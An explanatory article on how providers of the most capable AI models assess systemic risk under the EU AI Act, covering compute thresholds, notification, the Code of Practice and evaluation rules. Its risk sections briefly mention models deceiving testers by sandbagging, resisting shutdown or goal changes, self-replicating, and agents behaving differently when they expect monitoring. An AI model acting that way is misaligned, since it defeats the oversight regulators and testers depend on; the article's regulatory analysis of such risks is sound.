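# How providers assess the systemic risk of their own models under the EU AI Act

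## What does the EU ask of the providers of the most capable AI models?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess for themselves what large-scale harm their models could do, take the safeguards they consider necessary, keep records and report to the European Commission. No public authority approves the models before their release. The Commission may check this work and fine companies that have done it badly.

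The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, which it sorts into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists social scoring among the banned practices, and CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. Chapter V covers the models underneath these applications separately, because the same model can be used in applications at every level.

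### The terms

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different applications. According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. For example, a chatbot is a system, and its model is the trained network that produces the answers.

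The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. They apply wherever the company is based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. An American or Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

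Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts downloads, cloud services, integration into applications, and access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's servers) as ways of doing this. It also counts internal use that is essential to a product or service for third parties or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

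The Act mostly does not apply before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development up to that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces ties model providers' obligations to the same moment. This is slightly at odds with Article 55, which also covers risks that stem from a model's development. The sensible reading is that the duty begins at release, but a provider can meet it only with work done earlier. A model used only for research inside the laboratory probably stays outside Chapter V, however capable it is.

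Some providers release a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download open weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further, and the provider cannot recall the copies. If a provider instead offers the model only through an API, the weights stay on its servers.

The AI Office supervises these providers. It is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

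### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk is the most difficult of the terms, and all of Article 55 depends on it. Its definition, in Article 3(65), has several elements.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold changes as the technology advances. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. It is unclear how strictly to read "specific". *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, lists lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons development, problems of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. The first two plausibly require a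 very capable model, but disinformation does not, so its inclusion suggests a broad reading.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society at large. The harm may have already happened or be "reasonably foreseeable". Since foreseeable harm counts, a provider cannot wait for the first accident before assessing the risk. The Act defines risk in general as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but it gives no figure for either, or for "significant".

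Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the firms that build on the model and the customers who use their products. A weakness in one model can appear in thousands of products whose makers did not cause it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its lifecycle.

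All of this gives a provider general direction but no way to measure systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, an early draft by Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), calls systemic risk in AI "undertheorized" and draws on finance, climate change and cybersecurity, where the concept has already shaped regulation. In finance, a banking supervisor can at least add up what banks owe one another. No such quantity exists for the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, so the provider has to reason from tests and scenarios.

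### The four duties

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of the model or to defeat its safeguards. The evaluation must aim to find and reduce systemic risks, so a test of general usefulness does not count. Article 55 names no protocol and sets neither a minimum effort nor a pass mark. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page indicates that the legislators wanted providers to evaluate a model especially before first placing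 it on the market, with adversarial testing that may be internal or independent and external, "as appropriate". Read alone, Article 55 appears to allow a provider to do all of the testing with its own staff.

Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. This is the broadest of the duties, covering risks from the model's development, release and use, including use by people the provider has never dealt with. Under Recital 114, assessment should continue over the model's entire lifecycle, so a single report at launch is not enough. The provider decides nearly everything of substance, including which scenarios to take seriously, how likely they are, which safeguards to apply and how much risk may remain afterwards. Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back.

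Point (c) requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafting creates a difficulty because the definition refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while the duty in point (c) falls on the provider of a *model*. When something goes wrong in another company's product, the model's provider has to learn of it and then decide whether its model contributed. It also has to decide what information is "relevant" and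 what delay is "undue", as Article 55 gives no number of days.

The last duty, point (d), is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold it. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring, so the work done under point (b) loses much of its value. What counts as adequate depends on the attacker, because protection that is good enough against ordinary criminals may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service. The provider decides first which of these attackers to protect against.

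Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the content of a duty in advance, from standards, which leave it to be worked out case by case. Article 55 is a collection of standards because it uses words such as "adequate", "relevant" and "state of the art". Standards suit this law because a list of tests written into it in 2024 would have been out of date before the first company had to apply it. But they also mean that a provider and the Commission can disagree in good faith about what the same paragraph requires.

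Under the second paragraph of Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Providers who use neither must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The third paragraph requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain in this way confidential, including trade secrets. Providers must therefore write their assessments for the AI Office, not the public.

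### Approval, certification and self-assessment

EU laws on dangerous products differ mainly in who has to be convinced that a product is safe enough before it goes on sale.

A company may not sell a new medicine until a public authority grants it a marketing authorisation. In the EU's centralised procedure, the European Medicines Agency examines the company's evidence and the Commission makes the decision. Licensing an AI model would mean a similar form of prior approval.

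For all but the simplest medical devices, by contrast, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the legal requirements. A national authority designates and supervises these bodies. The AI Act also uses them for certain high-risk AI systems.

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, requires very large online platforms to identify the systemic risks of their own services and take measures against them. The AI Act uses similar vocabulary and requires much the same of the providers of the most capable AI models. Platforms must also undergo an independent audit, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not require of model providers.

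Product law also allows self-assessment, but under tighter conditions. Some manufacturers may skip assessment by a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If their product contains a high-risk AI system, those standards, or common specifications adopted in their place, must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Model providers can assess themselves without applying any such standard.

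The AI Act itself requires outside assessment of some AI systems but not of the models they run on. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, makes the AI Office responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. These are systems that legally require a third-party assessment and were built by the same company as their underlying model. Notified bodies will carry out the tests on the Commission's behalf. A biometric identification system could therefore need outside clearance even though the far more general model it runs on does not.

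### Why duties and not a licence

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, had no separate regime for general-purpose models. It regulated systems according to their intended purpose, which works badly for a model with no particular purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for the providers of what it called foundation models, including identifying and reducing foreseeable risks before release. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy published a joint paper asking instead for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, out of concern for European developers.

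The compromise of December 2023 took something from both sides. It put binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, added further duties for the most capable models, and left much of the detail to codes of practice. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in spring 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* stresses the choice of binding rules when most initiatives elsewhere were ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The negotiators, too, argued mainly about whether duties on models should be binding. They hardly discussed whether an authority should approve the models first, because none of their positions provided for a licence. EU product law, the framework they were working in, also favoured rules without prior approval, since it generally makes the manufacturer responsible for showing that its product complies.

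### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Its power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The amending Regulation, informally called the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. Much of the press attention went to its delays to the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* states that the Regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties on models, and the text confirms this. The Regulation leaves all four points of Article 55(1) unchanged. In Chapter V it changes only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to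 give a code of practice general validity across the EU by a formal implementing act. It also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but does not specify a sum or a number of staff.

Under *Article 111*, the provider of a general-purpose model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Until then, two models with similar capabilities can have different legal positions because one came out a few weeks before the other. The exception will probably matter less even before it expires, because providers replace their leading models several times a year and the extra time does not carry over to new models.

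## Which models are covered, and how is the AI Office told?

The four duties in Article 55 apply only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model is classified as one and how the AI Office learns of it. The provider usually knows first, because the classification depends mainly on how much computation the training takes.

Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them can expect a dispute.

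### Two routes into the class

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Act's definition of "general-purpose" sets no numerical threshold, so the guidelines add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is too narrow to count, and a model outside the rule of thumb can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

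The first way a model can enter the systemic-risk class is by having high-impact capabilities. Technical tools, indicators and benchmarks are supposed to show whether it has them, but the guidelines leave the choice of tools to later legislation. In the meantime, under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb.

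The second route is designation, where the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so the Commission probably has little experience with such alerts.

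The criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* summarises. The annex also covers benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of its users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A widely used model could therefore enter the class even if it was fairly cheap to train.

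### Estimating the training compute

For most language models a provider can estimate the training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) active per token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and then working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

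The guidelines use the total number of parameters, but they recommend this formula only for dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, so using the total would overstate the computation. The guidelines' more general method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, so its result depends on the number of active parameters.

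Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because it is dense and Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives the same figure and attributes it to RTR, the Austrian regulator.

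A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed, and the average share of that speed they reached. In one example, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

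The guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run. If the provider generates artificial training data and does not publish it, the computation for this counts too, even for data it discards, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. Computation for safety tests does not count, because tests do not make the model more capable. Failed experiments that only taught the staff something do not count either, nor does training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training.

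The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions. This margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, since the whole range, about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. It matters more for models near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. The guidelines require such a provider to keep monitoring its compute, but not to notify the Commission unless it learns that the model has exceeded the threshold or will do so.

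### Notice and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the AI Office without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. The second trigger is more important because companies reserve chips and plan training runs well in advance, so the guidelines expect them to estimate total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before anyone can use it, and before the provider knows what the model will be able to do.

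The notice can be short, but it should include the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the dedicated email address for notices. Companies that were already training or planning such a model for the EU market when the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify the AI Office.

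The guidelines require notification in fewer cases than the Act does. Under Article 52, a provider must notify if its model has high-impact capabilities, however the model came to have them. Two footnotes in the guidelines base the duty on compute alone. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a separate one for downstream modifiers trigger it (a modifier counts as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission explains). If a company matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would count as having systemic risk under Article 51 and the company would owe all the duties of Article 55, but on the Commission's reading it would not have to notify anyone.

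With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", but the provider bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, despite its training compute. The European Commission expects the provider to support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is not complete. It also strongly advises providers to add details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model is likely to use. The Commission will accept the argument only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

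A provider cannot get an exception by arguing that safeguards such as filters work well on a model that would be dangerous without them. The Commission says such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to assess its safeguards by asserting that they were good enough.

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments, and must give its reasons either way. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider's response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the information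 turns out to have been incomplete or misleading, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

### Designation, reassessment and the public list

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk in two situations. If the provider should have notified the Commission but did not, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply retroactively from the day the model acquired high-impact capabilities. If the provider was not required to notify, the Commission can still designate the model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, but the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

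A provider that disagrees with a designation based on Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A model that entered the class through its training compute has no such procedure. Its provider can argue against the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 does not expressly provide for removing a model that was among the best at that time and that newer models have since overtaken. This is odd, because the guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as a moving standard. The Commission could presumably agree to reassess such a model, but the Act does not require it to.

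The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It is unclear whether this list exists. The Commission's page for Article 52 lists only the guidelines as a further resource, and its August announcement on enforcement links to codes, templates and guidelines but not to a list of models. Without a list, a company that builds on a model has to rely on its supplier or on public estimates of compute to find out whether the model is classed as having systemic risk. Outsiders also can't see whether any provider has persuaded the Commission to make an exception.

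### Is 10^25 still the right number?

As of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold. It could do so without reopening the Act by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note of February 2026 made this review one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the number and that it had not committed to doing so.

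The compute threshold dates from 2023. The class is supposed to contain models with capabilities at or near the frontier, but a fixed threshold identifies them less accurately as chips get cheaper and companies train larger models. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Many of them will be well behind the best models, but their providers must still either carry out the full assessment or convince the Commission that they need not. The AI Office has to deal with all of them as well as the handful of models that matter most.

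The threshold can also miss highly capable models, which is more worrying. As methods become more efficient, a model below the threshold can be more capable than an inefficiently trained one above it. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, makes this easier. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model does. The compute a model uses to answer questions does not count either, because it is not training, even though more of it can help the model solve harder problems.

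Raising the threshold would reduce the first error but make the second worse. A threshold of 10^26, for example, would exclude Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption, but also any recent model that reached much higher capabilities with the same compute.

The compute threshold decides only who has to notify the Commission and who carries the burden of proof afterwards. It can serve that purpose even though, for the reasons above, compute should not be treated as a measure of danger. Its advantage over capability tests is that a provider can calculate compute before training begins, while a benchmark needs a model to test. The provider can also influence a benchmark score through its choice of prompts and tools, and a benchmark becomes less useful when most models reach the top score.

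*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register, supports using compute for now on similar grounds. It calls compute an imperfect proxy but more practical than the amount of data, and says that relying fully on benchmarks would give too little legal certainty. But it also asks for the option of a capabilities-based alternative. The recital on the threshold, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks and indicators.

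The Commission has some of the groundwork for this. *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) lists six expert studies published by its Joint Research Centre, including one on compute thresholds, one on ways to identify high-impact capabilities, and one on a model's reach. There is therefore a stronger case for keeping a compute trigger than for keeping it at 10^25 with no other criteria. A higher figure would be reasonable if the Commission also adopted benchmarks that oblige providers of efficient models to notify it. Without such benchmarks, the Commission has to find those models itself.

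### The protein model that stays outside

Some models do not count as general-purpose, so no compute threshold would cover them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one example, ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which helps scientists design new proteins, for example for medicines. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, while the two larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

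The authors divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They therefore want its provider to have the duties in Article 55. Their evidence for the danger is limited, because they rated the steps by their own judgement, based on the model's documentation, and did not test whether anyone could do more harm with ESM3 than without it. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

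Their legal argument is more convincing. A recital of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, so ESM3 could qualify. But the Commission's rule of thumb requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is too narrow. Annex XIII, however, lists biological sequences as a type of input or output that the Commission should consider when it designates models. The legislators apparently had biological models in mind, but the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk only if it is general-purpose.

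Qureshi and colleagues wrongly give the training compute of the smallest ESM3 as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it above the 10^23 in the rule of thumb. With their figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher number probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails the rule of thumb on compute as well as on language, and would still fail it if the language requirement were dropped.

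The paper suggests that the easiest short-term solution is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act, preferably while also revising the guidelines. The guidelines leave some room for this, since a model can exceptionally count as general-purpose without meeting the rule of thumb. It would still be a stretch to say that a model that only handles proteins performs a "wide range of distinct tasks". The paper also suggests that the EU could instead amend the Act so that the Commission can designate specialised models directly, or regulate them through its export controls or biosecurity rules. An amendment would take longer, but it would be more honest, because a protein model's danger has little to do with how general it is.

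## How does a provider judge whether its own model is safe enough?

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk, but gives no method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, supplies one in its Safety and Security chapter. The chapter has ten Commitments, each divided into Measures. Commitments 1 to 4 cover the assessment, up to the decision whether to release the model. Providers that sign the code are called Signatories.

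Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties it covers, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. The chapter therefore expects specialist teams, weeks of testing and usually outside evaluators, which a large AI company can afford more easily than a small firm that has just passed the compute threshold.

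Many of the Measures require methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", which it defines as what the providers of such models accept as best. The standard therefore depends partly on what providers do. If they all neglect a risk, the AI Office has to rely on outside research to show that they could have done better.

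### The Framework

Commitment 1 requires each Signatory to write a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk across its models. The Framework must set out the systemic risk tiers (levels of risk at which particular safeguards become necessary), the safeguards for each tier, and who in the company is responsible for what. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates, but the company has to explain its assumptions. Finally, the Framework must state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model, though a company may answer that they do not.

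The Signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. The four-week deadline will normally come first, because notification is usually due before the main training run. The Signatory then has to commit to criteria before it knows how the model will perform. This makes it harder to choose criteria to suit the model's results, although the Signatory can change the criteria later.

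"Confirmed" only means that the Framework has passed the company's own approval procedure. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, but the AI Office does not approve it. If a company confirmed its Framework on the last permitted day, the AI Office might have only about a week to read it before release.

During development the company runs lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in the Framework. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, describes an imaginary developer that tests its model each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools, though the Code prescribes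 none of these intervals.

A worrying result can trigger the full assessment, in which the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. The company must complete the assessment at least once before release. It must repeat the assessment when there are reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It doesn't have to redo parts that are still appropriate.

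The company must review the Framework every 12 months, counted from the model's release, or sooner if a serious incident, a near miss or a change in the company's methods casts doubt on it. The review must assess whether the Framework suits the models the company expects to have over the next year and whether the company has followed it, and must record any breaches and the reasons for them. A year is a long time in this industry, so the duty to review early will probably matter more than the annual date.

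### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 requires the provider to identify the systemic risks its model poses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as a two-track approach that combines an open search for risks with four compulsory ones.

The open search starts from five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy, economic security and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The company lists the risks that could stem from its model, taking into account past incidents, similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

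The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk are the elements of the Act's definition. Further characteristics also count towards a risk being systemic, such as harm that would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms. The company also has to consider where the risk could come from. The Code lists the model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies, such as deceiving users) and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do, for example through access to tools).

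The provider has the most discretion at this step. For example, it could drop discrimination by arguing that much weaker models can discriminate too, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. However, the Commission's 2024 questions and answers give harmful discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk. In a Future of Life Institute statement, the chapter's drafters asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Code requires a provider to search for additional risks and explain its search to the AI Office, but the provider may find none.

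Every Signatory must assess four risks whatever the open search finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The model enables attacks or accidents involving such materials, for example by making it much easier for people without training to produce a weapon.
- Loss of control. People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
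- Cyber offence. The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation. The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

A provider that considers its model harmless in one of these areas still has to analyse the risk and give its reasons.

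For each identified risk, the Code requires the company to develop scenarios of how the harm could come about, but leaves their number and detail to the company, as "appropriate". METR suggests several. In one, a person with basic knowledge of biology produces a dangerous pathogen with step-by-step guidance from the model. In another, an AI system finds weaknesses in the power grid and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week. The choice of scenarios affects the rest of the assessment, because a company that considers only amateurs will not test whether its model helps experts.

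### From tests to an estimate

Commitment 3 covers the analysis, which begins with "model-independent information", the Code's term for evidence that does not come from testing the particular model. The company can get it from scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews or surveys of people the model might affect. The Code requires the company to search for such information but lets it decide how extensive the search should be.

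The company then evaluates the model. It may use question sets, simulations, adversarial testing or "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. For the full assessment, Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result).

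Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why external validity is hard to achieve. Anthropic, an American AI company, had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Testing it among cooperative colleagues had revealed little about how it would handle customers who wanted to exploit it.

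The tests must also bring out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A weak prompt or too little computing time can make a capable model look harmless. The company therefore has to match the skill of the potential misusers in its scenarios and test the model with the tools it is likely to have in products. It must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). This concern has some basis, since Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which AI agents behaved differently when they expected monitoring.

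Under the Code, a doctorate or three years of relevant work experience indicates that a member of the testing team is qualified, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The team needs enough computing power to repeat its runs and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that access, testers cannot easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. A provider whose decision depends on its safeguards must test those too, including against people who try to get around them.

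METR points out that benchmark scores do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. Risk modelling is supposed to connect the two by tracing the steps through which a scenario could lead to harm. For a cyber-attack on a hospital, for instance, the provider would ask who might attempt it, which steps the model would make easier, and what obstacles the attacker would still face.

Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code requires both estimates but hardly restricts their form. An estimate can be a probability distribution, a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is defensible, because nobody has good data on how often AI-assisted attacks with novel weapons occur, and a precise figure might be only a guess. But an estimate of "moderate" is hard to prove wrong, and the AI Office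 cannot compare one company's "moderate" with another's.

After release, the provider continues the analysis through post-market monitoring, which can include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and searching public forums for signs of misuse.

### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code is stricter than Article 55 about who tests the model. Besides the company's own tests, it requires qualified independent external evaluators to evaluate the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions.

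"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the Signatory financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the Signatory's control. The European Commission's text does not specify whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. Presumably it does not, or few organisations could do the work, but it is doubtful whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one provider would count as independent. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience with model testing and proper information security. The Signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission.

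The first exception applies if the company can't find suitable evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then proceed without them, but must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company decides how much weight to give that uncertainty.

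The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

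The comparison with the new model has three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different risk scenario.
2. The new model scores no higher on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

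The company must allow for uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

It would be unreasonable to require weeks of outside testing for every small variant of a known model. The date-based route is harder to justify, because a model could become a reference without being assessed under the Code. This matters less as newer models outperform those older ones, because a clearly more capable successor fails the benchmark condition. It is also unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become a reference for later models. If it can, several small increases could add up to a large one without an outside test.

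After release, unless the same exception applies, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, if available, to the models' chains-of-thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before answering). It must publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on matters such as user data and public safety, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

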